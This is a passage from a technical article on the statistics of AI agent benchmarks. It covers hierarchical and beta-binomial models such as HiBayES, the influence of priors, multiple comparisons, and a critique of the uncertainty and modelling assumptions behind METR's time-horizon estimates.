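| Centred on 20, SD 10 | 20 | 5 to 35 | 99.6% |

A prior with a standard deviation of 10 points carries as much information as about 12 additional tasks (0.124/0.1²), which is more than the evaluation has. Such a prior can be reasonable if it summarizes earlier tests of similar agents. Without such tests, the clear win for A in the last row comes mostly from the evaluator's assumption.

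Hierarchical models are therefore most useful for estimates about single tasks or task families, and for tables where some cells have many runs and others have few. They are not a substitute for adding more tasks.

### HiBayES

The best-known software for hierarchical Bayesian models in AI evaluation is HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues introduced it in *HiBayES* (May 2025) for evaluations with complex structure and little data, including those with fewer than 20 results. Its models add effects on the log-odds scale, as mixed models do, and draw the effects at each level from a shared normal distribution.

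The posterior of such a model has no exact formula, so HiBayES samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible parameter values that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. By default, the software runs four separate walks, called chains. It discards the first 2,000 steps of each chain as warm-up, then keeps 2,000 to 4,000 samples.

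Luettgau and colleagues list several checks on the result. The number of divergences, which are points where the numerical calculation breaks down, should be close to zero. R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1. Because successive samples resemble one another, the software also estimates how many independent samples they are equivalent to. This estimate should be at least the number of samples drawn per chain.

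The sampler often fails to converge when there are few groups. If the spread between tasks might be close to zero, the task effects must shrink with it, so the sampler has to take tiny steps in that region and large ones elsewhere. HiBayES avoids much of this problem by writing each effect as a mean plus a spread times a standard normal variable, and sampling the mean, the spread and the variable separately.

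The HiBayES model for agents has separate overall means for language models, difficulty levels and tasks, but the data depend only on their sum. Although the priors keep the three means finite, only their sum, or a difference between effects of the same kind, is meaningful.

Passing these checks means that the software has explored the posterior properly, but the model may still describe the agents poorly. To test the model, the evaluator can run a posterior predictive check, which simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones, for example by counting the cells in each where every run had the same outcome.

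### The beta-binomial distribution

All-or-nothing cells are the main reason why Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model for agents. A binomial model gives all runs in a group the same success rate p. A beta-binomial model first draws a success rate θ from a beta distribution with mean p, and then draws the runs with that rate:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

successes ~ Binomial(m, θ)

The concentration φ, which other authors call κ, controls how far the rates spread around p. When it is large, all rates are close to p and the model is nearly binomial. When it is small, most rates are close to 0 or 1. The variance of the number of successes is

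m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)/(1 + φ))

The last factor is the overdispersion, the amount by which the variance exceeds that of a binomial distribution. Two runs that share a θ have a correlation of 1/(1 + φ). The table shows the effect for five runs with an average success rate of 50%.

| Concentration φ | Correlation between runs | Chance that all five runs agree | Variance relative to binomial |
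|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 6% | 1.0 |
| 6.8 | 0.13 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 49% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 83% | 4.3 |

The beta distribution is convenient, and Wang found that it fits the distribution of success rates across questions well.

### GAIA with four language models

Luettgau and colleagues tested the approach on 165 GAIA tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 without extra reasoning. They planned ten repeats per task and model, for a total of 11,650 results. The number of results varied by model, from 4,664 for o3-mini to only 789 for GPT-4.5, fewer than five per task. On most tasks, a model's attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

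On these data, a beta-binomial model with a term for reasoning effort scored better than binomial models with and without that term on WAIC, a criterion that estimates how well a fitted model would predict new results.

Luettgau and colleagues include a task effect in the published equations for all three models, although they describe the binomial models as having no separate success rate for each task. Unlike the binomial models, the beta-binomial model also allows one language model to be unusually good at one task, because it draws a new θ for every combination of task, language model and effort level. Its better fit is evidence for the agent-by-task interaction described in the previous section, but provides little evidence about whether tasks differ in difficulty, since every model in the comparison allowed for that.

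The comparison is also weak evidence about reasoning effort. The winning model differs from the model without reasoning effort in both its reasoning term and its beta-binomial distribution, and either could explain the better fit. A cleaner test would compare beta-binomial models with and without the reasoning term. The estimated effects are more informative. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at all three difficulty levels, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

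The intervals for the effect of reasoning effort included zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Each model had run at only one effort level, so the data could not show any effect.

### Overdispersion in other benchmarks

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) combines the beta-binomial distribution with the Rasch model and applies the result to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. On both, the beta-binomial version fitted markedly better than the binomial one. The agents' rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

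The stable rankings are to be expected, because when every agent has the same number of runs on every task, the Rasch model ranks agents by their total number of successes, just as a plain average does. *Don't Pass@k* proves a similar result for a simpler Bayesian method, whose posterior means under a uniform prior rank models in the same order as average accuracy. A ranking can therefore stay the same under a different statistical method even when it depends on one or two lucky runs.

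*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model in more detail. The benchmark asks AI scanners to rediscover 95 known security flaws in open-source software. Ten language models, each tested with and without an AI-written briefing on the code, made four passes. Among flaw-scanner pairs with at least one success, 62% also had at least one failure.

Even with so many mixed results, the runs agreed more often than independent runs would. Simecek and colleagues compared models by their expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21 on the difference. Spread over 1,900 cells, that is about 8% more probability on the left-out results, on average.

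Both models were also extended to let some flaws separate strong scanners from weak ones better than others. This improved the binomial model by about 45 but did not improve the beta-binomial model. An analyst who used only binomial models might have concluded that the flaws differ in this respect, when the extra parameters were probably just absorbing overdispersion.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) estimates the concentration at about 6.8, the value in the second row of the table above. It tested 50 language models ten times each on 50 security flaws, and its statistical model already allowed for three kinds of ability. The researchers chose flaws that language models find only some of the time, so the figure may not apply to ordinary benchmarks.

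Overdispersion can come from the agent-by-task interaction or from a shared cause, such as a busy server or a broken web page, that makes runs close together in time succeed or fail together. With only one batch of runs per cell, the beta-binomial model can't separate the two. If the interaction is the cause, more runs will give a precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that task, but if the cause is a temporary problem shared by the runs, more runs on the same afternoon won't help, and the evaluator should spread them over several days.

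A beta-binomial model can also lose the benefit of pairing. If it draws each cell's θ independently for the two agents, with no shared task effect, it treats them as if they had attempted different tasks. The standard error of A's lead would then be about 0.20 instead of 0.11.

### Stability and accuracy

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models from the HiBayES package. On question-and-answer benchmarks, it reports that methods that ignore the data's structure give biased estimates and may find spurious differences between models. It also varies the amount of data from an agent benchmark. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shift substantially, while the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning are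 four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Stability is desirable, but stable estimates can be inaccurate. An evaluator who always reported an effect of zero would have perfectly stable estimates. A prior centred on zero produces stability partly in the same way, because it pulls noisy estimates towards zero whatever the data.

Suppose that a plain, unbiased estimate of an effect has a standard error of e, and a prior shrinks it to a quarter of its size. The new estimate varies four times less from one sample to the next. It is also wrong by three quarters of the true effect on average. If the true effect is β, the average squared errors are

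plain estimate: e²

shrunken estimate: e²/16 + (9/16) × β²

The shrunken estimate is more accurate only if β is less than about 1.3 standard errors. For larger effects, it is still more stable but less accurate. The hierarchical models in the ICML paper may have gained their stability in a better way, by using data from related tasks, but comparing stability alone can't show whether they did.

An estimate from a few tasks should change when other tasks replace them, so movement in the cluster bootstrap's estimate is not necessarily a fault. The interval around the estimate should be wide enough to allow for this change. The decisive test is coverage, which requires simulated data with a known answer. D'Oro and colleagues tested their bootstrap this way, and Bowyer and colleagues did the same for a small hierarchical model, which reached the target coverage. With real data, an evaluator can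 hide most of the runs, fit each method to the rest and measure how far each method's estimates are from the plain average of the full data.

### A prior that decides the result

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses an invented example to show what a hierarchical model can add. Models A and B answer three sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A's true accuracy is 50% on all three. Model B's is 52.5% on the smallest set and 50% on the others, so B is better by 0.8 points when averaged over the three sets. In the simulated results, B gets 115 of the 200 questions right, and every other score is exactly 50%.

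The bootstrap interval for A's average lead over B runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. Longjohn and colleagues' hierarchical model gives an interval from −2.1 to −0.3 points, which is entirely below zero, as it should be because B is better. They credit the prior with reducing the noise from the smallest set.

For each model, the prior is worth about 4,000 imaginary answers per set of questions, 20 times the number of real answers in the smallest set. Half of these imaginary answers are correct for A and 52.5% for B, so the prior already contains the conclusion that B is better on all three sets. Recalculating the example with other priors shows how much this affects the results.

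| Average accuracy assumed in the prior | Data used | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 52.5% | None | −3.9 to −1.1 |
| A 50%, B 52.5% | All | −2.1 to −0.3 |
| A 50%, B 50% | All | −1.0 to 0.8 |
| A 52.5%, B 50% | All | 0.1 to 1.9 |

The published prior favors B over A before any questions have been answered. If the two models' priors are swapped, the same answers put A ahead. When both models get the same prior, the interval includes zero, as the bootstrap interval does.

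An informative prior can be legitimate, though Longjohn and colleagues mention the difficulty of choosing one as a drawback of the method. If the prior favours one of the two agents being compared, it should come from earlier data, and the evaluator should also report the result with a neutral prior.

### Priors for the spread

Priors for the spread between groups are easy to overlook because they don't openly favour any agent. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for the standard deviation between the two domains, in log-odds, which puts 95% of the prior probability below 0.2.

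The estimated accuracies were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. Under the prior, a gap at least this large has a probability of less than one in a million. The example still works because the data from thousands of questions outweigh the prior, so the estimates for the two domains hardly move. But the model's estimate of the spread would be about 0.35, compared with about 1.3 when estimated from the two domains alone, so its predicted range for the agent's accuracy in a third domain would be far too narrow.

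With small samples, the same prior would badly distort the estimates. If an agent solved 9 of 20 coding tasks and 17 of 20 reasoning tasks, the prior would shrink the gap between the two domains from 40 percentage points to about 2. HiBayES is meant for small samples, so users need to change this default first.

The HiBayES prior for the spread between GAIA tasks has a scale of 0.5, while Hardy and colleagues estimated that spread as a standard deviation of 2.4. With 165 tasks, the data can outweigh the prior. With ten, the prior would pull the estimate down from 2.4 to about 1.7, even if the evaluator knew every task's success rate exactly.

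A prior can also look vague but be very strong. For a real image benchmark, Longjohn and colleagues gave each of the two beta parameters an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. But the parameters add up to the concentration φ, and a φ in the thousands means that all tasks are almost equally hard. Under this prior, agent A's ten results would still leave a probability of more than 90% that all tasks are almost equally hard, although A solved five tasks every time and three never. The HiBayES prior for φ has a mean of 10 and avoids this problem.

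A prior predictive check can expose such mistakes. The evaluator draws parameters from the priors, simulates a few hundred evaluations and checks whether they resemble any real benchmark. The first prior above would produce domains that nearly always score within a few points of each other. After fitting the model, the evaluator should refit it with the scale of the prior on each spread doubled and then halved, and report any conclusion that changes.

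### Exchangeable tasks and agents

Partial pooling assumes that the members of a group are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to score higher than another. The assumption fails if some tasks are known to take ten minutes and others ten hours, and pulling the estimates for the long tasks towards the overall average would then overstate the agent's performance on them. Using a separate average for each level of difficulty, as in the GAIA model, solves this problem.

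Related tasks, such as those from one software project, are another exception. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group test prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and add these clusters to a hierarchical model. On tests of how well language models resist adversarial prompts, their method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

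A hierarchical model can mislead when the agents don't belong to the same population. Suppose seven older agents average 40%, their true scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and a new agent scores 60% with a standard error of 10 points. A model that treats the new agent as another draw from the same population gives its observed score a weight of 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so it estimates the agent's true score at 44%. That estimate would be sensible for a minor variant of an old agent, but it would hide most of a real improvement if the new agent were built on a much better language model. To account for such a difference, the evaluator can give the new agent its own mean or include a predictor such as release date.

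### Equal agents or too little data

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two language models by their 95% highest-density intervals. They judge the models to be different if the intervals don't overlap, equally good if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and the result inconclusive if the intervals overlap only partly.

Under the last part of the rule, two agents can count as equal just because there is too little data to tell them apart. Suppose agent C solves 3 of 4 tasks and agent D solves 500 of 1,000. With uniform priors, C's interval runs from 33% to 97% and D's from 47% to 53%, so they count as equal under the rule. Yet C has an 81% probability of being better, and there is only about a one in eight chance that the two are within 5 points. Testing C on fewer tasks would widen its interval and make a finding of equality more likely.

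*Don't Pass@k* also requires non-overlapping intervals before declaring a difference. This rule has the opposite fault of missing real differences, as in the earlier example of overlapping leaderboard intervals.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by using the posterior of the difference between the agents. Each sample from the fitted model contains a value for each agent, so subtracting one from the other gives a sample of the difference that accounts for any correlation from shared tasks. The evaluator then chooses a margin and calculates the probability that the difference falls inside it. With the flat prior in the earlier table, the probability is 96% that A is better, 82% that it leads by more than 10 points and 18% that the agents are within 10 points of each other. An evaluator could not call the agents equal on this evidence, and a user who has to pick one should pick A.

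### Pooling and multiple comparisons

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page, the framework extends to many models or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments". Luettgau and colleagues likewise say that multiple comparisons need no correction, because one statistical model estimates all the parameters together.

Hierarchical models protect against false alarms from multiple comparisons by partially pooling the agents. When the agents' scores differ by no more than chance would explain, the model estimates a small spread between agents and pulls their estimates together. In the earlier example of ten useless prompts, it would pull the winner's 61% most of the way back to 46%. Estimating the parameters together doesn't provide this protection without pooling. If each agent's effect has its own wide prior, the estimates are the same as in separate analyses, and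 28 comparisons among eight equal agents will produce as many false alarms as 28 separate tests.

The protection that shrinkage gives depends on how much the true scores vary across all the agents compared. If the standard deviation of the true scores is k times the standard error of one score, the shrinkage weight is w = k²/(k² + 1). A 95% credible interval for the difference between two agents then excludes zero only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96/√w times the standard error of that difference.

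| Agent spread ÷ standard error | Standard errors needed | Chance of declaring two equal agents different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.9% |

For comparison, Holm's correction for 28 pairs requires the largest difference to be at least 3.1 standard errors. Pooling is stricter than this when the agents perform similarly and more lenient when their performance differs widely.

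Partial pooling gives little protection against false differences when the spread among agents is large relative to the standard error, which is common on leaderboards. Suppose a leaderboard has eight equally good agents and several very weak ones, so that the spread is three times the standard error. The 28 comparisons among the eight good agents will produce about 1.1 false differences on average, compared with 1.4 without pooling. Adding very weak agents weakens the protection for the good ones because it widens the spread.

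The Bayesian guarantee also differs from that of Holm's correction. If the priors match the real distribution of abilities, on average at most 2.5% of the declared differences will point in the wrong direction, however many pairs the evaluator examines. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive, and this limit does not depend on a prior. Someone announcing that a particular agent is the best needs that stricter guarantee, or at least a prior that keeps weak agents from determining the estimated spread of abilities among strong ones.

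Pooling also doesn't correct for choices made outside the model. If an analyst tries five priors and three likelihoods and reports the combination in which A wins, the posterior doesn't account for that selection.

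## METR's time horizon estimates

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents by how long people take to do the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed in half of its attempts. METR defined the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of horizons against release dates is often cited in debates about how fast AI is advancing. The chart shows exponential growth over several years, but each point is estimated from a couple of hundred tasks with a handful of runs each, and the estimate depends on the choice of tasks and fitted curve.

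A horizon of two hours means that an agent is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually needs less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The agent's success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

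### From success rates to hours

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length. The curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the slope β, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

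METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a sensitivity analysis from March, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and therefore a slope of about 0.6. The fitted curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
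| Predicted success | 98% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 50% | 40% |

With such a shallow curve, a small error in success rates causes a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double to about 24 hours.

To find h and β, METR maximizes a weighted log-likelihood, summed over the tasks:

Σ w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

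S is the share of successful runs on a task, so extra runs don't give a task extra weight. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has weight w = 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and counting it as one. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

### Why the intervals are so wide

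METR's estimates in early 2026 use Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in 79 families. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, which tests how well agents optimize AI research code. The other 66 are very short software tasks. METR typically runs each agent eight times on a task, although it describes its usual procedure as six runs.

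For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt the work and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The times range from about one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then runs, and refits the curve each time. The intervals therefore apply to similar tasks in general, not just the 228 in the suite. As in the earlier examples, resampling at every level counts some of the variance twice, but that matters less here than the scarcity of long tasks.

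METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite then had about 170 tasks and, according to METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), too few that took people more than two hours. If a resample contains the harder long tasks, the fitted success curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If it leaves out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, there is little data to lower the curve at long task lengths, and the crossing can move to a much longer task length. The upper limit is therefore 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit.

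METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, the increase would have narrowed the interval around a time horizon estimate by about 14% on a logarithmic scale. Adding tasks close to an agent's horizon narrows the interval more, because those tasks directly show the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%.

The improvement did not last, because the next agent was better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 on the larger suite as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 12 times the lower, compared with 11 times for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. There are few very long tasks, their human times are more often guesses, and Opus 4.6 solves so much of the suite that its failures provide little information.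 METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap repeats the same analysis on different tasks, so it can't reveal a mistake or a questionable assumption that affects every repetition. The next table separates the uncertainty that METR's intervals include from some of what they leave out. Most of the figures come from METR's sensitivity analysis. The figure for failed human attempts comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's January note.

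| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent agents |
| Noise in human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower for the best agents; 0% to 60% is plausible |
| Failed human attempts | No | 28% to 47% higher if counted |
| Other kinds of work | No | 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use |

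The bootstrap intervals also did not reflect an error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026, because every resample was fitted with the same faulty procedure. The procedure included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values. It maximized 10 times the log-likelihood minus β² instead of the log-likelihood alone, which favoured small slopes and made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong agents this moved the 50% crossing towards longer tasks, so the correction lowered the horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. Weak agents had the opposite bias, and the horizons of agents in between changed less.

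### Short tasks and the shape of the curve

Even without the penalty, very short tasks strongly influence estimates of long horizons. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a minute, but agents occasionally fail these. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve reduces this loss, so such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

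As a test, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The blogger shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had found a similar problem in the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve below its success rate on shorter tasks. shash42 also objected to drawing conclusions about AI timelines or international competition from "just 14 samples".

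In its January note, METR largely accepts the point about sample size. It argues that the original suite was adequate for estimating a long-run trend, but that the shortage of long tasks was becoming a problem. METR had kept the logistic curve because it is easy to understand and quick to fit, and because there were too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. Reproducing METR's results already takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

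In March, METR tried eleven alternatives. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for an occasional failure on an easy task. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared errors or simply averaged results on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting an agent's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent gave the best predictions. Fitting a separate slope for each agent is more flexible, but the data are too noisy for this to improve the predictions. Using one slope for all agents is the extreme case of partial pooling. It lowers the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8.

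Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion about the slope, then replaced the assumed straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that all 26 agents share. They also fitted a version with random effects for tasks and task families and a beta-binomial distribution for repeated runs. The beta-binomial distribution was needed because 83% of agent-task pairs had all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under METR's assumptions.

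Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In cross-validation on held-out families, both versions scored better on average than the shared-slope logistic model on all 12 measures.

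The refit moves the estimates for some agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's original 95% intervals. This qualifies METR's finding that reasonable modelling choices generally produce estimates within those intervals. But the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the refit barely changes the recent estimates.

### Five research tasks and noisy human times

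Most of the suite is private, but the prompts and solutions of 34 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, are public. An agent might do better on public tasks if they were in its training data. Using only the private tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most agents, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the effect came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 had rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the agent had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization problems, so the scores are probably genuine. Removing five of the 228 tasks can still change the horizon by hours when those five are among the few that distinguish between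 strong agents.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. An agent that solves a task recorded as 20 hours may have solved one that takes 10. Capping all times at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

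METR also estimated the bias with a method called SIMEX. METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 in hours. The unadjusted figures for the last three methods follow from the percentage changes METR published.

| Method | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
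|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

After both adjustments, the four methods agree closely on about 5 hours, which is less than half the headline estimate and near the lower limit of its interval. That figure could still be wrong, because the private suite leaves out real successes and the extrapolation is very imprecise. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

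Other choices about human times would raise the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone works for five hours without success, the task may well take longer than five hours, and ErnestScribbler's estimates are higher because they account for such attempts. Replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary average would lengthen the recorded times by about 25%, while using faster experts would shorten them.

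### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to delegate work, but it is harder to estimate. METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve, so an agent's improvement on long, difficult tasks can flatten the curve and lower its 80% horizon.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) refitted the data with a Bayesian model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This allows two definitions of the 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

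The two definitions agree at 50%, because hard tasks lower the average success rate as much as easy ones raise it. They differ at 80%, because a success rate that high can fall further than it can rise, so hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Suppose the difficulties of tasks of the same length have a standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds. By the approximation used earlier for mixed models, an agent would need a 92% chance of success on a task of average difficulty to succeed on 80% of all tasks of that length.

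METR had estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes but a marginal horizon of only 0.8 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high, because METR had in effect computed the typical horizon.

In the comments on Moss's article, METR's side replied that its curve is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the curve to all results at each length, so differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length already make it shallower. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method measures the typical horizon but did not accept that it measures the marginal one, which requires averaging over the differences between tasks.

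A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model that used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's marginal estimate for the newest agent was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. The statistician suspected that the two models' results differed because they treated human times differently. Moss had used measured and guessed times together, so errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty and lowered the marginal horizon. The statistician's model calculated horizons using only tasks with measured times.

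Two Bayesian models of the same kind of data thus differ by a factor of well over ten. Until there are better measurements of human times, an 80% horizon depends more on the assumptions than a 50% horizon does. A 99% horizon cannot yet be measured. METR estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

### A clear trend with uncertain points

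METR considers it pointless to ask whether a new agent's time horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best. Given the slope of Opus 4.6's fitted success curve, a 10% longer horizon corresponds to a success rate only 1.4 percentage points higher on tasks near the horizon. A benchmark with a few dozen long tasks cannot reliably detect such a small difference.

The published intervals also make comparisons between agents look less precise than they are. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each agent, but a resample with unusually hard tasks would lower most agents' horizons together. A paired bootstrap would account for this by calculating the ratio of two agents' horizons in each resample, though METR expects this to reduce the uncertainty of comparisons only a little.

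The long-run trend is much more certain because the horizons span such a wide range. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of perhaps 3 seconds. Opus 4.6, released seven years later, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That is an increase of 13.8 doublings, or one every 6.1 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.6 months, and if it were 24 hours, 5.7 months. An error of a factor of two in its horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than a tenth.

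Errors that affect all agents equally matter even less. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each agent's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled values almost exactly matched METR's chart. Their doubts about converting ability into hours therefore don't affect the growth shown on the chart.

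The trend is less certain over short periods. If horizons appear to double every four months, they double three times in a year. But if the latest horizon is overestimated by a factor of two, they really doubled only twice, and the true doubling time is six months. Such an error is plausible because human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR estimated that about five of the 30 longest tasks have a measured human time. METR acknowledges that systematic errors in these times could distort its view of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

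Extrapolating the trend requires an assumption about its shape. Moss fitted four growth curves to the results and found that they described the existing data about equally well. One was exponential, two allowed growth to accelerate, and the fourth levelled off. The table shows the mean predicted dates at which the first three curves reach each of two 50% time horizons.

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
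|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. METR's side replied that adding results going back to 2019 would narrow the choice of curve. Moss added them, but the four curves still fitted about equally well, and none captured a visible bend in the trend.

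METR found that an exponential curve fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is consistent with Moss, whose alternatives stay close to an exponential over the observed period and diverge only later. METR also points to a published forecast in which changing one assumption about future acceleration moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

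### The suite of November 2026

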